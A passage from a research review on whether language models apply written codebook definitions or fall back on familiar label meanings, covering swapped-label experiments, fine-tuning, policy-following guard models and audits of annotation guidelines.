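GPT-4 scored 0.74. Even allowing for its ordinary mistakes, roughly nine in ten of its answers must have stayed with the usual meaning of the label. By the same reasoning, only about half did so on the mental health posts, where the rest either followed the swapped definition or were simply wrong. (If the scoring instead used the swapped labels, 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 nearly always followed the definitions. But Mohammadi and colleagues treat an answer that follows a swapped definition as a misclassification.)

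The difference between the two tasks makes sense because "contradiction" has a well-established meaning in logic, and language models have seen many exercises of this kind. Categories of well-being are vaguer, so a definition can influence the answer more. On the logic task, even the correct definitions lowered scores, from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral-7B.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested plainly false definitions, such as one saying that a contradiction is when the second sentence must be true if the first is. On the logic task, Llama-3's score fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with the false ones, close to chance, while Phi-3's barely changed. GPT-4 detected the inconsistency and declined to answer. This may be the most useful response for a researcher, but it would count as a failure on a simple measure of definition adherence.

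These results are more compatible than the studies' opposing conclusions suggest. A definition can widen or narrow a familiar category, as with toxicity, and it can give meaning to a label whose name has none. It seldom gets a model to use a familiar word for something quite different. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks.

### How old the models are

The tests do not cover the strongest models of 2026. The study by He and colleagues was published that year, but all its models have 7 to 9 billion weights. The newest model in the study by Casanova and colleagues dates from January 2025, and Mohammadi and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to quickly beat the scores they reported, and offered the tests as their lasting contribution.

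Newer models may well pass the elephant test, since developers have worked hard to make them follow long instructions. The flipped-label experiments also suggest that larger models more readily depart from a word's usual meaning. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow a written definition more closely. GPT-4 was by far the best of its group at the logic task, yet it largely kept to the usual meanings in that task. The tests are inexpensive to run, so it would be easy to check whether newer models pass.

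### Ordinary meaning or an inherited taxonomy

Halterman and Keith's term "background concept" describes most of these results more accurately than saying that the model still uses the categories it learned in pretraining. Ordinary English usage is enough to explain why a model answers "threaten" when the codebook has renamed threats "aid", so the answer is not evidence that an earlier dataset or its annotators influenced the model.

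A test for an inherited taxonomy would have to leave out the codebook and use categories that depart from common usage. Most people, for example, would call the announcement of a hunger strike a protest, but PLOVER classifies it as a threat. A model that chose "threat" from the category names alone may have learned the rule from PLOVER or from CAMEO. The available figures suggest that the four models had not inherited the distinction between statements and actions. They were fairly poor at making it until He and colleagues gave them definitions, although CAMEO dates from 2002.

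The Manifesto Project's codebook is on the internet, and Halterman and Keith think it is probably in the models' training data. Yet of their three datasets, the models did worst on the manifestos, even with the codebook in the prompt. This is weak evidence, because the 142 categories and very short passages make the task difficult in any case, but any exposure to the codebook in pretraining evidently did not make the models good at applying it.

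The toxicity results are also evidence against inheritance from a specific dataset. Of the five main datasets, the models best reproduced the texts of Jigsaw, whose comments come from a public competition in 2018, but their descriptions of toxicity fit Jigsaw's definition worst. If the models had taken their concept of toxicity from Jigsaw, their descriptions should have resembled its definition. However, that definition is only one sentence long, and a short definition may score lower simply because it is short.

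The distinction matters less to someone who only wants correct labels, because either kind of prior meaning can override the codebook. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) are concerned that researchers may never write a definition. A human coder asked to find protests will want to know whether a rally in support of a politician counts. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes such rallies, but CAMEO excludes them. A language model will usually start labeling when given only the word "protest", and the researcher may not realise that there was a choice to make.

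The term "inherited taxonomy" could fit one stage of training, the one that follows pretraining. At that stage, developers train chat models on human judgements of which answers are acceptable, and the people making those judgements often work from written guidelines. Such a guideline is a label taxonomy, and a model's idea of what is toxic may come partly from it. All nine models in the study by Casanova and colleagues had been through some kind of later training, so the results cannot show at which stage their concepts formed. Casanova and colleagues suggest comparing each model with its version from before that training. The comparison would be most informative for content on which the developer's guidelines and everyday usage disagree.

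## Experiments in training language models to follow a new category scheme

Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned models were much better at reproducing a project's labels, but it was unclear whether they had learned to follow the codebook. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same three political datasets. It found that fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels generally makes a model more likely to stick to those labels when the definitions change. Other researchers have designed training data to prevent this, with partial success.

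### Definitions under the wrong names

Like Halterman and Keith in their swapped-name test, Mishra and colleagues moved every definition in a codebook to a different label. For a document that human coders had labeled as a riot, the definitions might now call for "assassination", while the answer "riot" keeps the dataset's original mapping. They made ten such rearrangements and tried each on 1,000 documents per dataset. These are the results for Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning:

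| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Invalid answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protests in the United States | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Random guessing would match the definition 12.5% of the time with the eight protest labels, 8.3% with the 12 Pakistan labels and 2.0% with the 49 manifesto labels. Mistral-7B therefore did slightly worse than chance on protests and little better on the other two. On protests and manifestos, it clearly tended to give the original label. On Pakistan, about two-thirds of its answers fit neither mapping, so much of the failure there may be general error.

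The problem persisted in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In a smaller test with one rearrangement and 200 documents per dataset, the model followed the definition for 24.5% of the documents in each of the two news datasets and for none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label for 45% to 57% of the documents, depending on the dataset.

### What fine-tuning changed

Next, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human-labeled training documents, with a separate LoRA adapter for each dataset. They then repeated the test with the same documents and rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

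| Model and dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, protests | −3.9 (−8.1 to −0.3) | +10.8 (6.9 to 15.4) |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | −0.2 (−3.2 to 2.8) | +29.4 (24.1 to 34.5) |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.7) | +7.8 (5.9 to 9.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, protests | −3.0 (−4.8 to −1.2) | +9.9 (8.0 to 11.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Pakistan | +1.2 (−4.0 to 5.7) | +19.0 (14.4 to 23.1) |
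| Llama-3.1-8B, manifestos | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.2) | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.7) |

The original label became more common under all ten rearrangements in each of the six cases. Definition adherence rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, where it rose less than half as much as the share of original labels. With the unaltered codebook, both models' scores improved on all three datasets, so a researcher who checked only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

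Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's share of original labels on the Pakistan data from about 21% to 50%. Definition adherence hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from documents that had previously received some other label. The model had hardly used the definitions before fine-tuning. It then learned the project's categories much better, but kept applying the project's labels even when the codebook assigned those names to something else.

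This is closer to an inherited taxonomy than anything in the tests without further training, because the labels of particular human coders caused the change. But English speakers would also use the original label for most riots, so the test cannot separate the project's concept from the everyday one.

The adapters were small (rank 8, applied to two of the matrices in each attention layer), and training made one pass through the data. Full fine-tuning or a larger model might give different results. The test also swaps the names of existing categories without changing their boundaries. Researchers revising a codebook are more likely to change a boundary, for example by deciding that rallies no longer count as protests. A model might follow that kind of change more readily than a swap that labels riots as assassinations.

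### Examples that agree or disagree with the definitions

Researchers can also put labeled examples in the prompt, usually the training documents most similar to the one they want to classify. With 20 such examples, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan data rose from 0.548 to 0.774. But Mishra and colleagues got most of this gain without a language model. They assigned each document the most common label among the same 20 examples, which scored 0.760.

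To see whether examples or definitions have more influence, the researchers relabeled the examples without changing their texts. The table shows Mistral-7B's weighted F1 when every definition had moved to a new label, averaged over five rearrangements. The first row is scored against the original labels and the other two against the new ones.

| Definitions | Examples | Protests | Pakistan | Manifestos |
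| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original labels | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Moved | Original labels | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Moved | Relabeled to match | 0.497 | 0.704 | 0.485 |

When the examples contradicted the moved definitions, the model almost never followed the definitions. Relabeling the examples to match restored 73% of the original score on protests, 91% on Pakistan and 88% on manifestos. A model with frozen weights can therefore adopt a new mapping quickly when given examples that use it.

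However, the definitions may have contributed little to this recovery. Renaming the labels consistently doesn't change which examples share a label, so a simple vote should score the same under the new names as under the old ones. Its scores would be 0.649 on protests, 0.760 on Pakistan and 0.515 on manifestos, all higher than the model's.

Definitions do seem to help when they agree with the familiar names. In another test, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels on the examples, such as "protest" and "rally", and counted how often Llama-3.3-70B switched from one to the other. Without a codebook, it switched on 69% of the relevant protest reports and 71% of the relevant manifesto sentences. Adding the original codebook cut these rates to 20% and 9%. On Pakistan, the rate fell less, from 89% to 79%. Adding the codebook also added a list of the valid labels, so the definitions may not explain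 all of the improvement.

### Why a model can ignore a codebook that never changes

These results make sense if a model can do well in fine-tuning without using the codebook when the codebook never changes. Suppose the training documents describe only riots and assassinations, and every prompt gives the same names and definitions for the two categories. Once the model labels both correctly, its loss is close to zero, and nothing in the training pushes it to use the definitions.

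Now suppose that a random half of the prompts swap the two names, and the correct answers change accordingly. For a model that ignores the codebook, each answer is right half the time. The best it can do is give each a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of

−log(1/2) ≈ 0.69

A model that uses the definitions can still bring the loss close to zero, so training now rewards using them. On this account, the effect of training depends on whether the link between labels and definitions varies in the training data. If it never varies, training tends to entrench the scheme, however accurate the labels are. Fine-tuned image models similarly keep their response to a cue when fitting the new data does not require changing it.

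Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to labeled examples. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts in which arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative". Because the label names no longer indicated the answer, the models had to work out the categories from the examples. Afterwards the models were much better at following flipped labels, an ability that ordinary instruction tuning had weakened. But a model that has learned to infer categories from examples may still neglect a written definition.

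### Training on annotation guidelines

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, trained a model to use written label definitions for information extraction, the task of finding and classifying things such as people, places and events in a text. Label names are a poor guide for this task because datasets define the same label differently. For example, one well-known dataset counts pronouns as persons and another does not.

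"GoLLIE: Annotation Guidelines improve Zero-Shot Information-Extraction" describes a version of Code Llama that reads each category as a short piece of Python code containing its name, definition and a few example phrases, then lists the items it finds in the text. To stop the model from memorising the categories of its nine training datasets, the researchers varied the prompts in five ways. The last column of the table gives the average F1 on other datasets when they left out one variation, compared with 55.3 for the complete method.

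| Device | What changes between training prompts | F1 without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling | The order of the categories | 55.9 |
| Paraphrasing | The wording of the definitions | 54.8 |
| Name masking | A placeholder such as "LABEL_1" replaces the category name | 54.6 |
| Dropout | Some categories disappear from both the prompt and the correct answer | 54.0 |
| Sampling example phrases | Which five of ten example phrases appear | 49.9 |

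Each technique removes a shortcut. Shuffling and paraphrasing stop the model from recognising a dataset by the exact text of its guidelines. Dropout penalises a model that still labels "person" when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

On new datasets, a baseline with the same training data but only the category names scored 13 points lower (42.3) than the model with guidelines. On the test sets of the training datasets, the two models were almost equal (73.0 with guidelines and 73.3 without), presumably because the baseline had learned those categories from the training examples.

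The devices seem less important. Leaving out shuffling, paraphrasing or name masking made no statistically significant difference, and dropout had only a small effect. The example phrases mattered more, but they also give the model information about the category. This looks like evidence against the idea that varying the link between names and definitions is what helps, but Sainz and colleagues removed one device at a time, so the others may have compensated. Their training datasets also defined categories such as "person" differently from one another, so the link varied somewhat even without masking.

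They also compared categories in the new datasets that had a counterpart in the training data with those that did not. With guidelines, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on the familiar categories and 47.5 on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 41.2 and 31.6 for the baseline. A 34-billion-parameter version scored 54.7 and 51.4, narrowing the gap from 7.1 points to 3.3. A familiar category name did not always help, because the new dataset could define it quite differently.

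### Political parties labeled as organizations

One of GoLLIE's errors shows the trained model still applying an old category scheme. A test dataset on politics has separate categories for political parties and other organizations, and its guidelines define both, but GoLLIE often labeled parties as organizations. Sainz and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many news stories about parties but had no category for them, so the annotators of that data had labeled parties as organizations.

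The guidelines raised F1 on parties from 11.2 to 34.9. A party is also an organization in ordinary English, which may have contributed to the remaining errors. But training had repeatedly rewarded the model for using the broader category, which fits its behavior well.

Sainz and colleagues suggested training on more varied categories, which De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025) tried in *GUIDEX*. They had Llama-3.1-70B invent and define categories and annotate about 10,000 web documents, which produced 28,677 different category names. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents and then on human-annotated data like GoLLIE's. Compared with training on the human-annotated data alone, this raised F1 from 58.6 to 65.3 on parties and from 38.4 to 51.2 on scientists, whom models tend to label simply as persons. The average over seven datasets rose by only 1.4 points.

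These gains may not mean that the model got better at reading definitions. More than 90% of the category names in the group of datasets that includes the politics test also appear among the invented ones, so the model may have learned some of the new categories directly. The newer base model seems to have helped more than the invented categories, since the version trained only on human data already scored 58.6 on parties, compared with GoLLIE's 34.9.

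A model can also score poorly because it followed its instructions. One dataset's guidelines include years in the category "time", but its annotators didn't label years that way. GoLLIE labeled years as "time", following the guidelines, and scored 3.5 on that category.

### Guard models and rules they have not seen

Guard models, which check messages against a safety policy, have the same problem in commercial use. Meta trained Llama Guard to classify messages under a fixed list of risks such as violence and self-harm. During training, Meta shuffled the category numbers and sometimes left categories out, but the definitions of harm stayed the same. A shop, however, may want its chatbot never to offer discounts, and a hospital may need to allow anatomical terms that another company would block.

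*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynaBench, a test built from rules of this kind. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 72.1 on six conventional safety benchmarks but scored 13.1 on DynaBench. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no special training as a guard, scored 68.8 on the conventional benchmarks and 60.7 on DynaBench. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, because the researchers had to present each policy to it as a single extra category called "Policy Violations". DynaBench also contains long conversations and rules that require counting, which are difficult in themselves.

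A more controlled comparison used one model, Qwen3-4B, and varied its training data. The researchers wrote or generated about 5,000 rules and combined them into 40,000 different policies, each with a conversation that either followed or broke it. None of these rules appeared in the test.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard (conventional safety) | F1 on DynaBench (new rules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
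| Safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on safety datasets barely helped the model follow new rules. Training on varied policies helped with both new rules and conventional safety categories, even though Hoover and colleagues had kept those categories out of the policies. Some of the improvement on DynaBench may have come from the training and test conversations being of the same general kind.

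In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for text and images by varying a taxonomy instead of a set of rules. They shuffled the category numbers, switched between broad and fine versions of the list, and removed some categories at random. If the right category was missing, the model had to recognise that none of the others fitted and suggest a name for the risk.

Using the taxonomy of another dataset, Aegis 2.0, ProGuard chose the right category for 49.0% of unsafe texts, compared with 25.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general model. But when Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories, Gemini tended to force content into those that remained. Its F1 for recognising that no category fitted was 31.8, compared with 63.6 for ProGuard. ProGuard's suggested names for the missing risks were usually poor, averaging 20 out of 100 for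 similarity to the real name. Yu and colleagues did not test the shuffling and removal separately, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### One image under two policies

Even if a training set contains varied policies, a model could learn that nudity, say, is usually forbidden and ignore the exceptions if those policies never disagree about the same item. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this in *PolicyShiftGuard* by training on pairs that show the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. For example, a medical policy might allow an educational picture of an exposed body, while a family policy blocks it.

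To label the pairs consistently, they first had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a medical setting, and took a majority vote. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. During training, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for "this violates the policy" under the blocking and the allowing policy, and m is the target gap between them. Suppose m = 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8. The gap is 0.2, so the loss is 0.8. Raising both scores equally because the image looks risky leaves the loss at 0.8. The model can lower the loss only by responding to the difference between the policies.

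The test used policy definitions that the model had not seen in training. The test scores answers in pairs and counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, so a model that blocks everything scores zero.

| Model | F1 on unseen policies | Pair score on unseen policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
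| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 67.0 | 70.4 |

PolicyShiftGuard was best at changing its answer with the policy, although Gemini classified more individual images correctly (78.3% against 69.9%). People reached 90%. A model can be good at spotting risky images without being good at changing its answer when the policy changes. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, another specialised guard, had an F1 of 54.7 on the unseen policies but a pair score of only 2.2.

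Song and colleagues found that training on the additional prompts improved the 7-billion-weight model only when they used the pair loss. The model's F1, averaged over familiar and unseen policies, rose from 72.9 before this stage of training to 76.9 with the pair loss, but fell to 59.2 without it.

But ordinary fine-tuning on varied policies, without pairs or any shuffling, already gave a pair score of 67.2 on unseen policies. Randomizing the order and names of the policies reduced this to 57.5, and pair training then raised it to 70.4. On this measure, pair training therefore scored only about three points higher than the simplest method, though the gain in F1 was larger. Pair training also lowered the pair score on familiar policies from 83.1 to 73.8.

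### Loosening a fixed taxonomy

*AdaGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that later training can loosen a category scheme that fine-tuning on fixed labels may have entrenched. Feng, Ding and colleagues started with Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model built around predefined risks. Its 4-billion-parameter version detected only 1.9% of the violations in DynaBench, and its overall accuracy was 51.6%, about what a model would get by approving everything.

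The training data contained about 11,000 records of requests to AI agents and what the agents did, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. A label such as "R3" referred only to a rule in the current prompt. Some examples kept the agent's actions the same and changed a permission or an exception. Others kept the policy and changed the actions, for instance from carrying out a request to refusing it. Accuracy on DynaBench rose to 71.8%. The original model may have failed partly because it was unfamiliar with this kind of task, so the improvement may not come entirely from loosening its old categories.

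The ability to follow unseen rules also seems to depend on the kind of data used in training. Feng and colleagues report 89.3% accuracy for AdaGuard on their own test of agent behavior, compared with 67.3% for a DynaGuard model of the same size. On DynaBench, the DynaGuard model scores higher, at 74.2% compared with 71.8% for AdaGuard. A model that follows unseen rules in customer-service conversations may still misapply unseen rules about software tools.

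Ant Group took a similar approach in *SingGuard* (2026), which edits a policy's scope or exemptions and then relabels the same content. Its model averaged 74.2% accuracy under changing rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reads the developer's policy with each input and reasons about that policy before answering. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 89.2 on user prompts, close to ProGuard's 90.0, but only 73.3 on model responses, compared with ProGuard's 81.3. These benchmarks label each message once, under one definition of harm, so they don't test whether the model would change its answer under a different policy. Pairs like those in PolicyShiftGuard would test this better.

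### The missing comparison

Most of these results fit the idea that varying the link between labels and definitions during training makes a model less tied to one category scheme, but none of the experiments isolates that effect. In the DynaGuard comparison, the varied policies also covered different subjects from the safety datasets. GoLLIE's baseline had no definitions, so its lower score doesn't show how a model would perform if it saw the same definitions every time.

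A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same documents. One copy would always be given the same codebook. For the other, the names in the codebook would change at random with each prompt, and the correct answers would change to match. Both copies would then be evaluated with the test by Mishra and colleagues, using a codebook that neither had seen. This final test should also include some definitions with new boundaries, because a model could learn to match names to definitions and still overlook an exclusion for police.

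## Studies of annotation guidelines and how to specify a target category

The experiments on language models test whether a model follows a written definition, without examining the definition itself. But annotation guidelines can distort a dataset or define a category incompletely. A model that learns from the resulting labels reproduces the flaw, however well the model works.

### Sample questions that annotators copy

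Many test sets for language models consist of questions that paid online workers wrote after reading instructions with a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined whether the workers' questions repeat the wording of these samples. For each of 14 English datasets, most of them for question answering, they identified by hand the most common word pattern in the samples and then searched the finished dataset for it.

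On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples shared one pattern, and so did 60.5% of the collected questions. Four of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Pattern | Share of samples | Share of test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-TACO (how long events last) | "How long ..." | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | "How many yards ...", "How many points ..." and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
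| Quoref (what a word refers to) | "What is the name ..." and similar | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA (text and tables) | "Which is ..." and similar | 29.4% | 15.1% |

"How long" is also the natural way to ask about duration, so the match does not prove copying. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions. The students began 68% of the duration questions with "How long" when they saw samples and 38% when they did not. For the Quoref task, the corresponding shares were 32% and 8%. The study was very small, and the 38% suggests that much of the pattern would have appeared without samples, but the samples clearly had some effect.

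This bias affects which examples were collected, because the workers wrote questions and did not sort anything into categories. It still narrows what a category means in practice. A model that scores well on "temporal reasoning" may mainly be good at "how long" questions, and the test set can't reveal this because it has the same bias as the training set.

Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned several models only on questions with the pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. The smaller models had an average F1 of 55.9 with the pattern and 42.2 without, and a larger model had 54.5 and 50.0. These averages overstate the benefit of size, because DROP, which had by far the largest gap, is included only for the smaller models. Without DROP, the gap is 8.6 points for the smaller models and 4.4 for the larger one.

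Training on all the questions reduced the smaller models' average gap from 13.7 points to 4.0. On DROP, the score for questions without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9, slightly above the score for questions with it. Similarly, a cue learned by a fine-tuned image model fades when the new data contain enough cases that contradict it. However, the full training sets were also larger, which may explain some of the improvement. The remaining gap may not come from the instructions, since the questions without the pattern may be harder.

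Later papers cite these results, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments directly. One obstacle is that dataset creators often don't release their annotation instructions, which *Thinking Like an Annotator* (2023) describes as a major gap in transparency. Parmar and colleagues had to rely on instructions that an earlier project had obtained from the creators.

### Four definitions of a protest

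Omissions in guidelines also cause problems. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith compare how four projects define a protest: ACE, a program for extracting information from text; ACLED, a widely used conflict dataset; CAMEO; and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC).

| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protest by one person | No, needs a large number | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes, no size limit |
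| Protesters use violence | Yes | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Rally in favor of a policy | Not mentioned | No | No, coded as "diplomatic cooperation" | Yes, labeled "rally" |
| Labor strike | Yes | Only with a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

A news report of angry young people smashing shop windows may count as a protest in three of these projects but not in ACLED. Each definition is reasonable, since each project had its own purpose. But a model that learned "protest" from CCC's data would wrongly count supportive rallies in a project that needs CAMEO's definition, and users couldn't detect the mismatch from the label's name.

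Halterman and Keith include a 2021 study of their own, on police inaction during communal violence in India, among those that gave no definition. It asked a model whether police had failed to "intervene" without defining the word.

### How one missing rule reverses a result

Researchers seldom want labels for their own sake. They usually go on to estimate something from them, such as how protests affect an election. Halterman and Keith simulated what happens to such an estimate when the codebook lacks a rule. In each of 250 runs they generated 10,000 artificial documents, of which about 14.45% described a peaceful protest and 5% a violent event. Each document had an outcome, which can stand for the vote against the government:

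outcome = −2 + 1 × (peaceful protest) − 5 × (violent event) + other influences

The researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests, which is +1. A complete codebook excludes violent events. An incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so the annotators label both peaceful and violent events as protests.

With the complete codebook, the estimates centered on the true effect. With the incomplete one, they were always biased. One can work out the size of the bias from the settings, because the estimate approaches the average effect over everything labeled "protest":

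(0.1445 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5)) / (0.1445 + 0.05) ≈ −0.54

The incomplete codebook mislabels only 5% of the documents, but it would lead the researcher to conclude that protests reduce the vote against the government, when peaceful protests actually raise it.

A more accurate model does not help, because accuracy here means agreement with the codebook in the prompt. A perfect model would follow the incomplete codebook and label every violent event as a protest, and the estimate would still center on −0.54, with less random variation.

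Correcting the model's labels afterwards doesn't help either. The usual methods compare the model with human coders on a small sample. For a simple percentage, the correction is

corrected share = model's share − (model's share in the sample − coders' share in the sample)

Suppose the model labels 25% of all documents as protests, and also 25% of the sample, while the coders label 19.45% of the sample as protests. The corrected share is then 19.45%, which includes both peaceful protests and violent events. The true share of peaceful protests is 14.45%. The error remains because the correction only replaces the model's judgment with the coders', and the coders had the same incomplete codebook. Halterman and Keith used a version of this method for regressions, with 1,000 hand-labeled documents per run, and the bias remained.

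The simulation contains no real text and no language model, and Halterman and Keith chose the −5 themselves. If violent events had the same effect as peaceful ones, mixing them would not distort the estimate, and the sign reverses only when the effect of violent events is below about −2.9. The simulation therefore shows that a missing rule can distort an estimate in a way that cannot be corrected later, but it does not show how often this happens in published research.

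### When people disagree over the same codebook

If a codebook lacks important rules, people should have trouble with it too. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite a clear case. In a published study, coders sorted national leaders' statements about European Union summits into four categories, such as claiming credit and shifting blame. After several rounds of training, they reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha:

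α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Eddie Yang and colleagues later had the released codebook applied by independent coders, who reached an agreement score of only about 0.43. If chance would produce disagreement on 60 of 100 statements, that score corresponds to disagreement on about 34, compared with about 13 for the earlier score.

The codebook apparently left out some of what the original coders knew. The second group may also have been less skilled or had harder statements to label. But it had some help beyond the codebook. According to Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Yang's coders first labeled 20 shared texts and settled their differences, so the 0.43 may overstate how well the codebook works by itself.

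Nakamura and colleagues did not allow such discussion in their own study. The three of them and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, separately applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Agreement among the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where it was no better than chance.

On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and the agreement of 12 models with them, all except Mistral-7B, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, people's alpha averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people labeled differently. A mismatch between a model's label and a person's is therefore weak evidence of a model error when a second person might have chosen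 the model's label.

They then rewrote one of the codebooks, for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the three people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

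The human coders may have improved partly because they had labeled the same texts before and had developed the new codebook themselves, advantages the models lacked. Little can be inferred about the original study from the low starting point, because Nakamura and colleagues had reconstructed that study's codebook from the published article with help from GPT-5.5.

### Using a model's mistakes to audit a codebook

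Tai and Li propose a way to find the faulty rules. A model labels a development set, and the researcher identifies the category with the worst or most lopsided errors. The researcher then reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook and decides what went wrong. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the rule may be unclear, the human label may be doubtful, or the codebook may not cover the case. The researcher revises only unclear rules and tests the revisions on new documents.

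Tai and Li tried this on the Pakistan codebook with Llama-3.3-70B. The model did worst on the "other" category, correctly labeling only 42% of its cases and labeling 30% as assassinations. The codebook described "other" mainly as whatever fits nowhere else, while its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even without signs that the killer had targeted the victim. Tai and Li gave "other" its own conditions and required signs of targeting for an assassination.

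On 1,045 new documents, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, although the riot entry was unchanged. The average over all 12 categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed both the problem and the fix.

Another weak category was government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li blame the human labels, because coders gave opposite labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts. Of the six such reports they print, three are labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants. All three "combatant" reports mention helicopters or jets and none of the others do, so the coders may have been following an unwritten rule.

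A model trained on their labels could learn such a rule. On Tai and Li's development set, Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B found 70% of the attacks on civilians, while Llama, which had only the codebook, found 46%. The fine-tuned model was better on most categories, so the unwritten rule may not explain this gap. If it does, the model has learned a part of the taxonomy that the codebook does not contain.

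Two rules in the EU codebook conflicted. One classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the other allowed leaders to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li added a rule that such statements are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular. F1 for statements that share credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653 on new documents.

The Pakistan revisions also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B, but the EU revision did not clearly help it. A different EU revision, written to correct Gemma's mistakes, raised Gemma's F1 on shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Tai and Li did not test any of the revised texts on human coders. A higher F1 means only that a model matches the existing labels more closely, which would be no improvement if those labels were wrong.

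### A few hours of expert time

When an audit finds a gap, someone still has to decide how to fill it. Zeyu He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared ways of getting these decisions from experts. Two experienced mathematics teachers had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 kinds of move a tutor might make in an online lesson. The researchers had six language models apply the first version of the codebook to 6,595 remarks by tutors, then revised that version in several ways using the remarks on which the models disagreed.

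The table gives the accuracy of each method's best variant on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labeled. Six models labeled every remark, and the researchers combined their answers.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
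| Experts labeled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers, and GPT 5.6 Sol turned the experts' labels and reasons into new rules. The model working alone produced no improvement, probably because it could detect that two categories overlapped but could not determine where the experts would separate them.

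Three hours can't replace the six months, though. The experts took part after finishing their own codebook, by which time each had put in an estimated 300 hours. They also did the labeling task last of the three. The study covered only one project and two experts.

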